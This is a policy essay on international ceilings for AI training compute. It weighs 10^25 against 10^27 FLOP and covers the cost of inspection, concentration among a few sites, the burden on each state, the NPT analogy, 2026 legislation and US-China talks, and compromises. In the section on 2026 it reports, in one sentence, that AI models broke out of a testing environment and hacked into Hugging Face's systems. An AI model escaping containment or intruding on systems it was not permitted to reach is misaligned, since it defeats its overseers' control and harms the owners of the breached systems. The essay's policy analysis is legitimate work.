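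Staffing the inspections would be harder than funding them. Dividing the OPCW's 2026 verification budget, which includes work at headquarters, by the 3,530 inspector-days it worked on all its tasks in 2024 gives about €9,400 a day. At that rate, the second policy would cost about €50 million a year for a 10^26 ceiling, €530 million for 10^25 and €4.5 billion for 10^24. The last figure, roughly $5 billion, is about a seventh of what the New Carlisle site cost to build. But the inspectors would have to understand how developers train large models, and the companies they inspect would compete to hire them.

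These totals could be several times too high or too low. They depend on the number of sites, which nobody has counted at the two lower levels, and on the assumption that an 11-day visit would suit a data centre. An inspector could check the chips in a 325-chip cluster against the register in a morning. Reviewing the records of what those chips had done since the last visit, and deciding whether the owner had falsified them, would take much longer. Developers can also spread one run over several sites, which makes any count of sites less reliable.

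An inspectorate with a limited budget could choose sites at random, as the OPCW does. With 200 visits a year, or 50 a quarter, it could visit 50 sites every quarter. If there were 500 sites, a developer would have a 10 per cent chance of a visit during a 90-day run, and with 3,000 sites the chance would be less than 2 per cent. Those odds might deter a company with a reputation to lose, but would do little to stop a small group that needed to succeed only once.

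Inspectors could also combine the methods. Under a 10^24 ceiling, they might visit the 50 largest sites quarterly, the next 450 once a year, and a random tenth of the remaining 2,500 each year. This would take about 10,000 inspector-days a year, less than the IAEA's total. The scheme saves inspector-days by visiting each small site only about once a decade, which means giving up certainty about the clusters that only a low ceiling brings into scope. The larger sites would need reliable monitoring equipment between visits.

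### The case that a small number of sites is enough

Some evidence suggests that the task would be much easier. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Human Progress quotes an Epoch AI finding that industry's share of the computing power in its database rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. In the list of 19 existing clusters, the seven largest have 69 per cent of the capacity. An inspectorate could quickly cover most of the world's chips by starting with the biggest sites of a few American companies.

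Concentrated ownership would also let inspectors look for large or long jobs without visiting every building, if the five companies shared their usage records. Cloud companies already measure how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they charge for it. A developer without its own chips would probably rent from one of the five or a smaller competitor, and so would appear in that company's billing data.

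The argument that few sites would need inspection is strong if the ceiling covers only frontier runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,500 chips for 90 days, and few organisations outside the large cloud and AI companies have that many in one place. Someone could hide such a run only by building an unusually large secret data centre, the kind intelligence agencies expect to find.

The argument is much weaker at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, because the chips outside the five companies could complete many runs of that size. If the world had 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, other owners held about 3.5 million. In 90 days those chips could complete about 1,100 runs of 10^25 FLOP or nearly 11,000 of 10^24. Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection, that new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, by observing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their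 share of the total.

The large sites would not be simple to inspect either. A data centre with 100,000 chips has room for three simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP, and an inspector could recognise each by its size. The same site could instead hold 30 runs of 10^25 FLOP or about 300 of 10^24. Most of its customers would be serving finished models to users, and the inspector would have to pick out a group of 325 chips training a new one. Covering most of the world's capacity through a few companies would reduce travel, but under a low ceiling the inspectors would still have to examine what many thousands of separate groups of chips were doing.

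## Whether states would accept so broad a ceiling

Inspectors can enter a data centre only with the host government's consent. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would require few governments to stop anything, because the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about half that much. A ceiling near 10^25 would require at least four governments to halt work their companies already do, and would soon block public projects in several other countries. No government appears to have endorsed a ceiling at that level in 2026. The closest equivalent was a bill in the US Congress that would pause training above 10^25 FLOP, but only under American law.

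### What each state would give up

| States | Ceiling near 10^25 FLOP | Ceiling of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New models as large as most of its leading products | Only runs larger than any now known |
| China | New models as large as its biggest, and the chance to match the largest American ones | Nothing until its largest run with a public estimate grows 28-fold |
| France and Saudi Arabia | The next large model from Mistral or Aramco | Nothing for years |
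| South Korea, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, Switzerland and Spain | Nothing now, but possibly the next generation of models | Nothing for years |
| The other 184 UN members | The chance to train large models later | Very little |

The United States would give up the most, since its companies trained 26 of the 33 models that Epoch AI had listed above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty, which sets an even lower ceiling, would end the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to foreign inspectors.

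A low ceiling would also make America's advantage in hardware less useful. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 3,250 H100s, while one of 10^27 needs 325,000. US export controls can keep 325,000 advanced chips away from a Chinese company much more easily than 3,250. In November 2026 the US government tightened those controls to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in third countries, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. By accepting a 10^25 ceiling, Washington would give up most of the benefit of a policy it was still extending.

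China would have reasons both to accept and to reject a 10^25 ceiling. Its companies could train models as large as any new American one with chips they already have, but they could never train anything on the scale of Grok 4, which would remain on the market. If the Chinese government expected to obtain enough chips for a 10^27 FLOP training run, it should prefer a 10^27 ceiling, because its companies could catch up before anyone had to stop. If it expected export controls to hold, the lower ceiling would serve it better.

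France and Saudi Arabia each have one developer that had probably crossed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, though neither developer had gone far beyond it. Both countries also plan very large data centres, as do the Emirates, South Korea and the EU. A site with 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in three days. Under the ceiling, its owners could still use it to run finished models, but a government that had paid for it to train models at home would have little need for most of the chips.

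Among public projects, the largest Swiss Apertus model and the Emirati K2-V2 were both within a factor of two of 10^25 FLOP, so a ceiling there would permit them but probably not their successors. A ceiling of 10^24 would rule out both programmes at their current scale. The objection that a ceiling would end publicly funded national models is therefore strong against 10^24, the level that MIRI and Miotti proposed, but much weaker against 10^25.

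These states could even gain from such a ceiling. Renting the chips for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a national research programme can afford. Under a 10^25 ceiling, a Swiss or Korean public institute could train a new model as large as any that OpenAI could lawfully begin training. Without a ceiling, or with one at 10^27, no public institute is likely to keep pace.

The 184 states with no known developer would give up little at first. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, they would not pay for the inspectorate, because the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. But the 184 states would have to declare any cluster above 16 H100s. To leave, they would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable such clusters. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and has no comparable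 penalty. Only the Executive Council could amend the agreement. Other members could make recommendations, but the council could ignore them.

### Models trained before the ban

Proposals differ on what should happen to models that already exceed the ceiling.

Miotti would outlaw existing models trained above the ceiling. This would treat past and future models alike, but it would now remove most leading commercial products. Scher and colleagues would leave these models in use, because they think it is infeasible to stop people from using models whose parameters are public, and would cap further training at 10^23 FLOP.

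That limit is about 0.3 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4o. It would allow a developer to correct faults and add some recent information, but not to do the kind of post-training that turns a base model into a reasoning model. Even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, upgrading GPT-4o in this way would use nearly four times the limit. Companies would therefore keep their products but could not improve them much, and customers would see them slowly go out of date.

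The House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced in September 2026, is stricter on this point. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. During the bill's pause, no one could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one.

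A complete ban on modification could undermine an agreement motivated by fear of weapons. If a developer discovered that users could get its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, it could filter requests with separate software but could not retrain the model to refuse them. MIRI's allowance of 10^23 FLOP suits a weapons agreement better, since a billion tokens of safety training on a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would use only about a fortieth of it.

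Politicians who support a ban do not propose taking away existing products. When Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders presented their legislation, Casar promised, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT" (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Miotti's 2023 rule would have broken that promise. For states to accept a ceiling near 10^25, it would almost certainly have to let existing models stay in use, and this exemption creates the main fairness problem.

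### Haves and have-nots

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China met this definition and could keep their arsenals. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

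More than half a century later, the five still have nuclear weapons, and many other members regard the bargain as broken. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. India never joined the NPT, which it calls discriminatory, and Indian officials have described the system as nuclear apartheid. Scher and colleagues model several parts of their draft on the NPT and credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but they do not discuss this complaint.

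A compute ceiling would create a similar division if it exempted older models. The depth of the division would depend on the level of the ceiling. The last column of the table shows how long it would take, if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, for a run at the ceiling to match a 2025 run as large as Grok 4's.

| Ceiling | Models above it | Countries with a developer above it | Grok 4's compute as a multiple of the ceiling | Years to close the gap |
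|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 100–130 (estimated, mid-2025) | 9 | 500 | 5.7 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 (mid-2025) | 4 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3 with public estimates | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 10^27 FLOP | none known | 0 | 0.5 | none |

No known model has been trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, so a ceiling there would be one that no country had yet reached, unless a company has secretly trained a larger model. At 10^25, American companies would own most of the existing models above the limit, which nobody else could lawfully reproduce. The lower the ceiling, the greater the advantage of having trained large models before it took effect.

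The NPT's privilege has no end date. Under a fixed compute ceiling the privilege would fade, because better algorithms would let latecomers match the old models within a few years. However, the weapons argument implies that the ceiling should be lowered, and if states cut it threefold each year, latecomers would never catch up. MIRI's restrictions on research would have much the same effect, because they aim to stop the progress that would close the gap. Developers who trained before the ban would then keep their lead for as long as the agreement worked, although their products would age.

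Several differences make the comparison with nuclear weapons less damaging. The nuclear powers were free to build more bombs, whereas American companies, like everyone else, would have to stop training large models. Companies also sell access to their models, and anyone can download some of the largest, including Llama 3.1 405B. A country without a developer could keep using a downloaded model even if its relations with the United States broke down. But people worried about weapons most want to prevent the publication of model parameters, so an agreement written for their purposes would reduce this benefit over time.

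Defenders of a low ceiling can argue that it is fairer than a ceiling high enough to restrain only the leaders, but this argument works only if the leaders also withdraw their larger models, as Miotti's draft would require. The leaders are least likely to accept that version. Without withdrawal, a low ceiling would still hold new training by a French company and an American one to the same limit, and the French company would be better able to compete under it. But a higher ceiling also sets the same limit for everybody. It restrains only the leaders because nobody else is close to it, and countries that are behind can hardly complain about being allowed to catch up.

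Exempting old models would also give every developer a reason to finish its largest run before the deadline. Scher and colleagues' draft exempts any model created before the agreement enters into force, so developers would have the whole period of negotiation and ratification to hurry. The NPT's drafters avoided this by choosing a cut-off date 18 months before the treaty opened for signature. Negotiators of a ceiling could likewise announce at the start of talks that no later model would be exempt.

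### Whether two governments could bring in the rest

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition including the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. The coalition would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions and visa bans as stronger measures if these benefits are not enough. MIRI's summary adds that states could ultimately take narrow military action against facilities developing superintelligence.

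The argument is convincing for countries with no developers. They would give up a hypothetical future industry in exchange for services they already use, and most of them depend on American chips. The November export rule shows how much power this dependence gives Washington. It requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

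Governments also resent this kind of pressure. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that on 15 November Singapore joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The next day Washington announced the rule that put Singapore on the licence list. A government treated this way might well sign a ceiling, but it would have good reason to doubt promises of permanent access to AI services in return.

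The history of the NPT is less encouraging about states with something to lose by joining. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the treaty, yet France and China did not join until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. Brazil joined in 1998. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea withdrew. Nearly every state eventually joined, as MIRI's argument would predict, but the exceptions were determined to have nuclear weapons. A ceiling meant to stop the first dangerous model would need every developer's government to join much sooner than France and China joined the NPT.

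Lowering the ceiling from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP would give France something to lose. France is also a nuclear power with a veto in the UN Security Council, one of the bodies to which MIRI's draft would have states appeal. Scher and colleagues accept that the Security Council's permanent members, and other countries with large economies or armed forces, will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. They leave those countries' place on the agreement's Executive Council to negotiation. A seat there would make a low ceiling easier for France to accept, but each new member would have a veto over the Executive Council's decisions, including challenge inspections.

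Scher and colleagues' prediction also assumes that the two leading governments are very worried about superintelligence. If any developer could cause human extinction, sanctions against an ally might seem proportionate. A weapons agreement addresses a smaller danger, so the United States would find it hard to justify punishing France for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP while American companies kept selling models trained with ten times as much.

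Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues propose copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan considers itself bound by the NPT without being a member and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Such an arrangement would be necessary at any ceiling, but it matters less to whether states would accept a broad one, because Taiwan has no known developer above 10^24 FLOP.

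### Where governments and companies stood in 2026

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. In a later summary, MIRI responds that many policies lack support until a crisis or a public campaign suddenly changes that.

The events of 2026 partly test this reply. Scripps News reports that in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Politicians and companies responded with bills, voluntary promises and a channel for reporting incidents. None of the main proposals from governments or companies included an international ceiling on training compute.

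President Trump has rejected the idea. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, his preferred name for AI in general, and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. His administration has also ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard. MIRI's draft would require approval before training starts.

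In late September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and does not limit the size of training runs.

Some company leaders want to go further than the president, but they too focus on the frontier. Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing AI enough for safety work to keep up. On 30 November he outlined American legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes. Under his proposal, developers would assess risks before training advanced models, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Amodei also said Anthropic had delayed the initial training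 of its next model by at least six weeks.

He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This objection applies most directly to a slowdown in one country. An agreement that China also obeyed would answer much of it, but only if inspectors could verify Chinese compliance. They would have about ten times as many sites to check at 10^25 FLOP as at 10^26.

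The House bill is the only major initiative of the year that would stop training at 10^25 FLOP. Its sponsors did not derive the figure from weapons, and the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust it every year. The bill would separately ban models that can help design nuclear or biological weapons, Scripps News reports. It would lift the pause once the new department had staff and safety rules, so the ceiling would not be permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the legislation, also includes a US policy of seeking international agreements.

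The bill didn't get beyond committee, but Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The new Congress will be friendlier, since Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, as Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67, so even if every Democrat voted for the bill, it would need 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin, who favours strong legislation, expects that to be very hard at present levels of concern.

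Voters are more sympathetic than the president. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. This shows support for slowing down, but not for a limit that would also stop a French company or a Swiss university, because the question did not mention one.

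In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the United States and China would begin a dialogue and meet by November. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

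Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the claim is unconfirmed and lacks details. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

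These steps resemble the start of the staged path that MIRI describes. The first stage is a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, the second includes secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs, and negotiations on limits come in the third. The United States and China now have something close to the declaration and have agreed on a channel, but the reported commitments include no notice of training runs and no limit on compute.

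An agreement is easier to reach in stages, but the stages may take too long to prevent weapons uplift. If Claude Opus 4 gave weapons uplift, a 10^25 ceiling would lose its margin around November 2027. The two governments would have to go from exchanging testing methods to enforcing a global ban within a year. They would have more time if uplift first appeared in much larger models, as some people expect.

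### Compromises between the two ceilings

The most developed compromise, proposed in Miotti and colleagues' 2025 plan and Aguirre's essay, would ban only runs above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a 10^25 ceiling would prevent 88 notable runs in 2027 and 2028. The compromise would ban about 25 of these and require licences for the other 63.

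France and Saudi Arabia would find licensing much easier to accept, since their companies could keep training. The EU already requires developers to notify it at the same level. A licence could also deal with weapons more precisely than a ceiling, for example by requiring tests for biological and chemical uplift and forbidding developers to publish the parameters of a model that failed. But this relies on evaluators to find the danger, and one reason for limiting compute was to avoid relying on them. If each government licensed its own companies, some would be lenient, but if American and Chinese inspectors decided, as in MIRI's draft, other countries would have to show their training code and data to their main competitors.

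States could also start with a high ceiling and lower it in steps, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START treaty required each country to phase out more than four thousand warheads, and the treaty spread the cuts over seven years. For AI, each cut would have to outpace algorithmic progress to reduce what developers could build. The table shows a ceiling that falls tenfold a year from 2027 until it reaches 10^25 FLOP, where it stays, again assuming a threefold gain in algorithms each year.

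| Start of year | Ceiling | Compute needed in 2027 for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| 2028 | 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2029 | 10^25 FLOP | 9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2030 | 10^25 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

Two tenfold cuts to the ceiling would reduce the permitted capability, measured in compute, only about elevenfold, and it would start rising again as soon as the cuts stopped. By the start of 2029, a run of 10^25 FLOP would match a run of about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in May 2025, nearly four times the compute estimated for Claude Opus 4. Lowering the ceiling gradually would give governments and companies time to adjust, but it would not prevent the uplift that some people already fear from models of that generation. It makes more sense as protection against much more capable models.

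Companies prefer limits that rise over time instead. OpenAI has described raising limits on AI gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar, and Finke's proposal for states is similar. A single agreement could combine both approaches by separating models by risk. States could raise the general ceiling when tests and safeguards improved, while keeping a much lower one for models trained on biological data, as Biden's executive order did with its reporting thresholds. Few national programmes train large biological models, so this would spare most of the states that would object to a general 10^25 ceiling. The lower ceiling would not cover a general-purpose model that learned enough biology from ordinary text to coach a novice.

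Negotiators could offer a shared model to states that would lose a national one. Scher and colleagues suggest pooling resources so that countries can benefit from AI without running fully independent programmes, and Miotti's draft obliges members to work in good faith on sharing the benefits. The parties could authorise one supervised run above the ceiling, adapt the model to their languages, and keep its parameters on secure servers. The shared model would be easier to guard against weapons misuse than a dozen national models with published parameters, and it would suit countries that mainly want a good model in their own language. Governments that want technological sovereignty, the stated aim of K2 Think V2's Emirati developers, would still depend on a service that other states could switch off.
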